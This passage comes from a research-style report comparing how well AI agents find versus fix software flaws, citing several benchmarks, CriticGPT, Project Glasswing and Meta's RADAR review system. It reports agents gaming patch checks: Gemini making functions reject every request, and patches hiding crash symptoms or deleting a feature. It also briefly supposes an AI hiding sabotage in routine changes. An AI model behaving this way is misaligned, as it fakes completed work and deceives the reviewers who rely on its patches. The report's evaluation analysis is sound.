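delete from project where id = ${projectId}
```

A successful patch added a condition that the project must belong to the user's organisation:

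```sql
delete from project where id = ${projectId} and org_id = ${orgId}
```

According to the title of the original report, the bug let users delete any organisation's project. Someone who had read that title would know the program needed an ownership check, and would only have to work out where to put it.

In BountyBench, whose models are now old, o3 patched 90% of the flaws with Codex but 35% in a simple agent that could only issue terminal commands. A low repair rate may therefore reflect poor editing tools as well as a lack of understanding.

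### Contracts that agents could not patch

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *CyberChainBench*. They collected 541 real attacks on smart contracts and asked agents to identify the flaw, carry out the attack or patch the contract. Codex with GPT-5.5 identified 37.5% of the flaws but patched only 23.4%. The older GPT-5.2 may have done slightly better at patching, but the paper gives its score as both 24.5% and 17.5%.

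To identify a flaw, an agent received little more than the contract's address and had to name the exact function that needed fixing and classify the flaw as one of five types. Agents patching a flaw also received the function, the type of flaw and a record of the original attack, but they still did worse.

A blockchain normally doesn't allow changes to a contract once it is in use, so Huang and colleagues could test patches for only 94 of the 541 cases. GPT-5.5 scored lower on patching than on identification for easy, medium and hard cases, so even if those 94 were harder overall, that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two scores. The gap was small for medium cases, where it scored 32.6% on patching and 34.9% on identification.

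A patch had to pass two checks. It had to stop the original attack, and it had to let past legitimate transactions go through as before. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but only about half of those also preserved normal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a more extreme case:

| Agent | Patches that stopped the attack | Patches that also preserved normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
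| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The easiest way to stop an attack on a function is to make the function reject every request. Agents did this during the benchmark's development, before Huang and colleagues added the second check. Gemini would have seemed almost perfect at repair if it had been judged only by whether it stopped attacks.

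### Whether the benchmarks really disagree

The three benchmarks used different definitions of both finding and fixing:

| | EVMbench | BountyBench | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as finding a flaw | A written report that an AI judge matched to the known flaw | A working attack | The exact function and type of flaw |
| What the patching agent knew | Which mechanism was broken | A description of the flaw | The function, the type of flaw and a record of the attack |
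| How researchers checked the patch | Existing tests and attack tests | Health checks, tests and one attack | The original attack and past legitimate transactions |
| Best finding score | 45.6% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Patching score | 90.2%, by GPT-5.2 with a hint | 90% | 23.4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from these definitions. If CyberChainBench had required patches only to stop the attack, GPT-5.5 would have scored 47.9% on patching, and finding would have looked harder than patching. If it had required agents to name only the function, GPT-5.5 would have scored 50.8% on finding, and the two tasks would have looked about equally hard.

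The definitions are only part of the explanation. Even when told the function and the type of flaw, GPT-5.5 stopped the known attack in only about half of the cases, far below the 90% in the other two benchmarks. The most likely reason is that the repairs were harder. Lunary needed only one condition to check ownership, whereas more than half of the flaws in CyberChainBench involved faulty accounting or prices that an attacker could manipulate. Fixing those may mean changing a calculation that ordinary transactions also depend on.

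These scores also don't directly measure how often an AI can fix the flaws it finds, because the patching agents worked on flaws that researchers had found. An AI's own discoveries may be easier or harder to repair. Codex with o3 found 5 of the 40 flaws in BountyBench and patched 36 of the 40 when given a description of each. The 4 it failed to patch could include none of the 5 it found or as many as 4, so its success rate on its own discoveries could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The higher end seems more plausible, since simple flaws are probably easier both to find and to fix.

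The same reasoning gives a more useful answer for CyberChainBench. If GPT-5.5 identifies 37.5% of flaws and can patch no more than 23.4% even with help, then it must fail to patch at least

$$\frac{37.5-23.4}{37.5}=38\%$$

of the flaws it identifies. This assumes that both rates would hold for the same contracts, which nobody has tested. It is still substantial evidence that, in hard cases, an AI can often find a flaw it cannot fix.

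### Patches that hid the crash

Checking a patch more thoroughly can greatly change the result. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, where mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker take control. For each vulnerability, the agent received the program, an input that made it crash and a report listing the functions active when it crashed.

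Many earlier benchmarks accepted a patch if the original input no longer caused a crash. PatchBench also required the patch to stop crashes on similar inputs that the researchers generated, typically dozens for each vulnerability, and to preserve the program's normal behavior. They checked normal behavior by running the project's own tests and by comparing the patched program's results on harmless inputs with those of a correctly repaired version.

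| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Preserved normal behavior | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

For these three agents, about two in five of the patches that stopped the original crash were wrong, even though they passed the test the agent could see.

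An example from an earlier benchmark that the researchers examined shows how this happens. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked in one kind of call. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the list and read memory it shouldn't have.

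The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the point in the virtual machine where the crash occurred, to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped that crash, but the compiler still produced bad instructions, and other parts of the virtual machine could still crash in the same way. If the first argument was a real list, the program passed the agent's check and used that list as if it contained all the arguments, which produced a wrong answer instead of a visible crash.

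Patches often suppressed the symptom away from its cause. In the earlier benchmark, the developers had fixed 92 of the bugs by changing code outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of those cases, the patch by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed one of the listed functions anyway and still passed the original test.

PatchBench contains only vulnerabilities whose cause lies outside the listed functions, so its solve rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs. Shen, Li and colleagues also moved the flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches in the earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. This resemblance suggests that the models remembered some of those fixes.

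In some of the PatchBench failures, the AI hadn't found the flaw it was trying to fix. Of 81 patches by Codex that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks, 41 added a narrow check near the crash, often because the agent hadn't traced the problem to its source. These agents had evidence of the crash and a list of possible sources, but many still failed to locate the flaw. This fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that an AI is more likely to correct a mistake when it knows where the mistake is. Other patches failed for different reasons. For example, one agent prevented a crash in the network program nDPI by deleting the whole feature in which it occurred.

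More computation made little difference. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks that Codex solved from 59.2% to 61.5%. At the standard limit, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed all of the stricter checks and found that 7.1% left part of the underlying flaw in place. Excluding those patches would lower the solve rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

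These results also cast doubt on the 90% patching scores in the other benchmarks. BountyBench, for example, tested each patch against only one attack, along with its other checks. Its score would probably fall if it tested more attacks and more kinds of normal use, though perhaps by less than in PatchBench, which deliberately selects misleading crashes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has to use the same flaws for finding and fixing, and give the same model the same tools and budget for both. *RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes close in one respect, because each model had the same information for both tasks. The researchers planted errors in files from 63 software projects and, without revealing where the errors were, asked each model to identify the type of error, name the faulty lines and supply corrected ones, all in one answer.

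However, more than half of the planted errors broke the grammar of the programming language, and ordinary software would catch most of those automatically. RepoDebug also scores repairs partly by how closely their text matches the original code, which can penalise a repair that works. Suppose a program calculates an average by dividing a total by the number of items in a list, but starts counting the items from 1 instead of 0. A model could fix this by starting the count from 0 or by subtracting 1 from the count before dividing. If nothing else uses the count, both repairs give the right average, but only the first changes the line containing the planted error. A model that chose the second could score badly on both location and repair even though its program works.

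PatchBench shows that a patch in the wrong place can pass a weak test without repairing anything. A fair test should therefore judge whether an AI has located a flaw by whether its explanation identifies the cause, and judge the repair by how the patched program behaves. The behavior checks must include tests the agent can't see and cover both normal use and related failures. For important cases, a person should also read the patch, since even PatchBench's checks missed some incomplete repairs.

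The repair should start from the critic's own report. If researchers supply an official description instead, they test whether the model can fix a flaw that an expert has explained, perhaps much more completely than the critic did. Running both versions is still useful because the difference shows how much a better report would help. The test should also include correct code to measure false alarms.

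Finally, researchers need to record the results flaw by flaw. Here is how such a test might turn out, with invented figures for 100 flaws:

| | Flaws | Repaired from the critic's own report | Repaired from an expert's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic located the flaw | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| The critic missed the flaw | 60 | none | 45 |

In this example, the critic fixes 60% of the flaws it finds. Of the 16 it finds but doesn't fix, it could fix 8 with a better explanation, and it couldn't fix the other 8 even with an expert's help. Failure to find flaws is a much larger obstacle overall, because the critic could have fixed 45 of the 60 it missed. Separate averages for finding and fixing would show that the critic found 40% of the flaws and could fix 77% with a description, but not that it found 16 it couldn't fix by itself.

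## How to divide review between AI critics and people

Review involves four jobs: finding flaws, confirming they are real, fixing them and deciding whether to accept the work. An AI critic that can't fix what it finds can still do the first job and leave the rest to people. This works only if people can confirm its reports without too much effort, and if someone has the time and authority to act on them.

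### The first experiment on people working with a code critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review short Python programs written by ChatGPT. They tested whether people reviewed programs better with its help, much as Saunders and colleagues had done with summaries.

To get training examples, the team paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the programs. In one program, a contractor replaced the first of these lines with the second:

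```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]    # n separate lists
return [[]] * n                  # one list, repeated n times
```

Both lines seem to return n empty lists, but in the second, adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs subtle, the team asked contractors to choose ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

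The same contractors ranked three AI critiques of the altered program alongside their own description of the bug. Because they had planted the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more complaints that were trivial or invented. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

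$$r+\lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a bonus for each one. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the longer one.

The team then tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. These are the results for ChatGPT's own mistakes:

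| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first critique |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person working alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person working alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though they still invented more than people working without it. Their critiques weren't noticeably more popular than CriticGPT's own.

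The contractors in these teams started from a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted those comments but less often added their own. A team that works this way will seldom find flaws that its critic missed.

Programmers reviewing code they maintain might do better than the people in this experiment. The participants had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, during which they could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the participants did worse than the AI mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries.

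Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs of that kind. The set of ChatGPT's own mistakes contains only those that an earlier reviewer had caught, so it can't show whether CriticGPT finds bugs that people can't. The programs were also short, and the team didn't test bugs that involve several files.

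### Whether people can confirm what a critic reports

One of CriticGPT's critiques is a good example of a flaw that is easy to confirm. ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to refuse access to any file outside a folder called `/safedir`. In simplified form, it checked a file's location like this:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access is not allowed.")
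```

CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder. Anyone can confirm the problem by trying `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which starts with the same characters but is in a different folder. CriticGPT also flagged symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. It suggested comparing the paths with the function `commonpath` or using a more robust method, which it didn't name. `commonpath` would block the similarly named folder but not the symbolic link, because the program would still treat a link inside `/safedir` as an ordinary file. A person could therefore confirm both flaws and still be wrong to accept the suggested fix.

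Other results in the same study give less support to the claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique had caught a bug they already knew about, but less well on whether it contained an invented one. The second judgment is closer to the one reviewers make in practice, because they don't know in advance which reported bugs are real.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

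This suggests that a critique can help people notice a flaw they would have missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which were probably worse than average, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the effect of the critiques. Some people may also have accepted incorrect critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

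Critiques were much less useful on difficult programming problems. An early version of the critic reviewed pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, and contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running either. The critiques didn't significantly improve their choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to write a correct program for these problems, and the critic wrote only one critique of each program. It often missed the bugs in the faulty ones, so the contractors often had no real flaw to confirm.

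Confirming all of a critic's reports can be slow even if each one is easy to confirm. Du and colleagues found that developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from an automatic tool. A second reviewer there also checks every alarm that a developer dismisses. CriticGPT's standard critiques contained about four comments each, which would take 40 to 80 minutes to check at Tencent's rate, about as long as the contractors spent reviewing a whole program. The comparison is rough because the code and the reports were different, but a critic that makes many doubtful comments could easily save no time.

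An AI can do some of the checking before a person does. The methods that Du and colleagues tested took between 2 seconds and 2 minutes per alarm and cost at most 12 cents. Working demonstrations of bugs also help. When Wu and colleagues sent them to Linux developers, the developers replied more than three times as often as they did to written reports alone. A proposed fix can help too, if the person runs it alongside the original program and looks for inputs that make the two produce different outputs, as Farrag did.

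### More reports than maintainers can handle

The largest public record of people checking AI reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic gives partner companies access to its Mythos models and also searches open-source programs itself. It reports flaws in those programs to their maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the findings at each stage. On November 2, 2026, it showed:

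| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside companies confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, which is high precision for such an open-ended search. But of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, Anthropic sent 3,225 (nearly two thirds) without this check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. The 94.2% figure doesn't apply to those reports.

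Confirming that a bug is real also doesn't show whether it matters. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions that maintainers are best placed to answer, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the project's security promises cover that kind of attack. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In a later batch of reports to curl, the maintainer had examined 34 and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

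Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck, which is much more critical of the project than Anthropic is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and their status. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of VulnCheck's breakdown: another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

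VulnCheck's count of 217 patched flaws is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 included only patched flaws that the ledger also marked as fixed. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every flaw that maintainers had released a patch for, even if they hadn't replied to the report. That is 12% of the reported flaws, rather than VulnCheck's 4%. The article also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

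The same difference affects the trend. VulnCheck reports only 15 more fixes between its September and November reviews. But Garrity's September article quotes a dashboard total of 421 patched flaws, so Anthropic's broader count had risen by 208 by November. Both increases are far smaller than the rise in Claude's total of possible flaws, which grew by 11,813 in the same period, or about 57 for every new patch in Anthropic's count.

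Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, therefore doesn't show that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, although VulnCheck interprets it that way. The duplicates were another burden on maintainers, though, because Anthropic reported many of them before noticing that they were duplicates.

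### Whether repair or people's time is the limit

Anthropic blames the shortage of fixes mainly on a shortage of people. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 critical or high-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. The company said the number was also low because most reports were recent and because some projects release patches without announcing them, which makes the patches hard to count.

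Companies seem to fix flaws much faster in code they own. In the same update, Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These organizations can assign paid staff to the work and accept the changes themselves, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

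This is good evidence that time and authority are a large part of the problem, but the comparison has gaps. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws Claude Security found in total, so the 2,100 patches could cover a small or a large share of them. Customers may have chosen the easiest flaws to patch. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the patches were correct, and in PatchBench, about two in five patches that stopped a crash failed stricter checks.

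Repair work can build up quickly even when each repair is manageable. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a project that fixed 7.5 of them one after another would need roughly 15 weeks. Larger projects can work on several at once, and less serious flaws may take less time, but some projects have received far more than 7.5 reports.

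KIberblick also runs a small AI search for flaws. It checks every finding before reporting it to the maintainers and includes a demonstration. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers fixed 80% of them. This is the site's favorable account of its own work, and the flaws it found may have been simpler. Still, the result suggests that maintainers can fix most reported flaws if the reports are few and easy to confirm.

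From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI models can now help write fixes, and other people with similar models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary protection where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It will also allow longer for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those that require changes to a technical standard.

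The first reason is weaker than the second if the main limit is maintainers' time. A proposed patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but someone still has to check that it removes the cause and breaks nothing else. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a similar shortage at the company. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them.

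Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches the code of projects that sign up. It sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they also take on the checking that Anthropic didn't have enough people to do. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for more AI checking and better patches, but they don't directly provide more maintainers.

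### Changes that Meta accepts without a person

Another way to save people's time is to let AI accept some code changes by itself. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that does this. Meta built it because AI was producing code faster than people could review it. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

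RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting rules, and changes that require additional reviews. For other changes, the requirements depend on the source:

| Source of the change | Main requirements for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| A fixed automatic edit, such as reorganizing imports | People have approved the editing rule in advance. |
| An AI agent following a standard set of instructions | Changes made with those instructions have caused no incidents in 60 days, and people have rarely rejected or undone them. The new change must have a low risk score and pass an AI review. |
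| A programmer | The author meets requirements for role and responsibility. The change must have a very low risk score, pass an AI review and then meet stricter criteria. |

The risk score comes from a separate model that predicts how likely a change is to cause trouble, especially a production incident (a failure in software already in use). By default, a programmer's change must be among the safest 5%. For AI agents, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.

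The AI reviewer then reads the change. It can accept changes such as deleting unused code or adding tests, but only if it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If there is any sign of a bug, a security problem or a major restructuring, the change goes to a person. RADAR also limits how many changes each set of instructions can produce in a day. Automated changes take effect after a short delay, so a person can still stop them.

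RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and accepted 331,720 into Meta's code. Adams and colleagues report that programmers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

These figures show that the accepted changes have caused little trouble, but not that the AI reviewer is good at finding flaws. RADAR deliberately selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they would probably have done better than the rest even without a review. The paper's own example of the risk score shows how large this effect could be. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, the other 90% cause 40%. The incident rate among the riskiest changes is then

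$$\frac{60/10}{40/90}=13.5$$

times as high as among the others, before any reviewer has looked at them. Selecting only the safest 5% or 20% could produce an even larger difference.

The two rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't accept. The record would still be good if all the incidents and all the undone changes came from the changes it accepted. The incident rate for accepted changes would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, instead of one fiftieth, and programmers would have undone them about half as often as other changes, instead of a third as often.

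Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. They add in a footnote that experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means a person would have missed them too. A better test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers as well as to RADAR, without telling the reviewers RADAR's decision.

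### What each arrangement requires of the critic

CriticGPT, Claude Security and RADAR represent three ways of dividing the work, and each depends on a different ability:

| | AI finds, people decide | AI finds and fixes, people approve | AI decides low-risk cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CriticGPT | Claude Security | RADAR |
| What the critic must do | Locate flaws and give evidence that people can check | Locate flaws and repair them without breaking anything else | Detect almost any flaw in the changes it accepts |
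| Must it be able to fix flaws? | No | Yes | No |
| What a false alarm costs | A person's time | A person's time, and perhaps working code | One ordinary human review |
| What people still have to do | Confirm reports, write fixes and look for missed flaws | Check the flaw and the fix | Review risky changes and check a sample of the accepted ones |

When AI finds flaws and people decide what to do about them, the critic can be useful even if it can't fix anything. Its precision matters a lot, as it does for OpenAI's deployed reviewer. People also have to keep looking for flaws themselves. If they only accept or delete the critic's comments, as the contractors mostly did with CriticGPT, they will miss nearly everything it misses.

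Having the AI write the fix saves people more work but is harder for both the AI and the reviewer. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security suggests a fix for each flaw, which a person must approve before it is used. The reviewer must judge whether the new code is correct in every situation that matters, which can be much harder than confirming one failure. This arrangement makes the most sense when the code has thorough tests and the reviewer knows the program well. It is weakest when a tired reviewer sees the tests pass and accepts a patch that only hides the symptom.

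An AI that decides low-risk cases alone only has to reject changes that might contain a flaw. It doesn't have to fix or explain the flaw. False alarms matter less here because a rejected change goes to a person, who would have reviewed it anyway if the AI weren't used. Missed flaws matter more because nobody else checks a change the AI approves before it takes effect.

Current critics still miss many flaws, so the safety of this arrangement comes largely from choosing the right changes. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 47% of wrong patches and 94% of correct ones. If only 1 change in 100 were wrong, the share of wrong changes among those it accepted would be

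$$\frac{0.01\times0.47}{0.01\times0.47+0.99\times0.94}=0.5\%$$

or one in 200, assuming the critic is equally good at reviewing low-risk changes.

Letting AI handle these cases could even reduce the total number of missed flaws, because people would have more time for the rest. Suppose a team has 500 low-risk changes, of which 5 are flawed, and 500 risky ones, of which 100 are flawed. If people review everything and catch half of the flaws, they miss 52.5 on average. If a critic with Opus's rates handles the low-risk changes, it wrongly accepts 2.4 of the 5 flawed ones and sends about 32 changes to people. People then review 532 changes instead of 1,000, and the team misses fewer flaws than before if they catch a little over 51% of the flaws in those changes.

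This calculation treats all flaws as equally harmful and assumes that the risk score works. A score based on past accidents may not detect deliberate sabotage. An AI could hide sabotage in a change that looked like routine cleanup, the kind that systems like RADAR tend to accept. The team would need to keep people involved wherever a small change could do great damage, however routine the change looked.

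The team would also need to check a random sample of the accepted changes. If people examined 600 of them and found no flaws, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 200 accepted changes contained a flaw that people can find. If people catch only half of the flaws, they would have to examine about 1,200 changes to support the same conclusion about all flaws.
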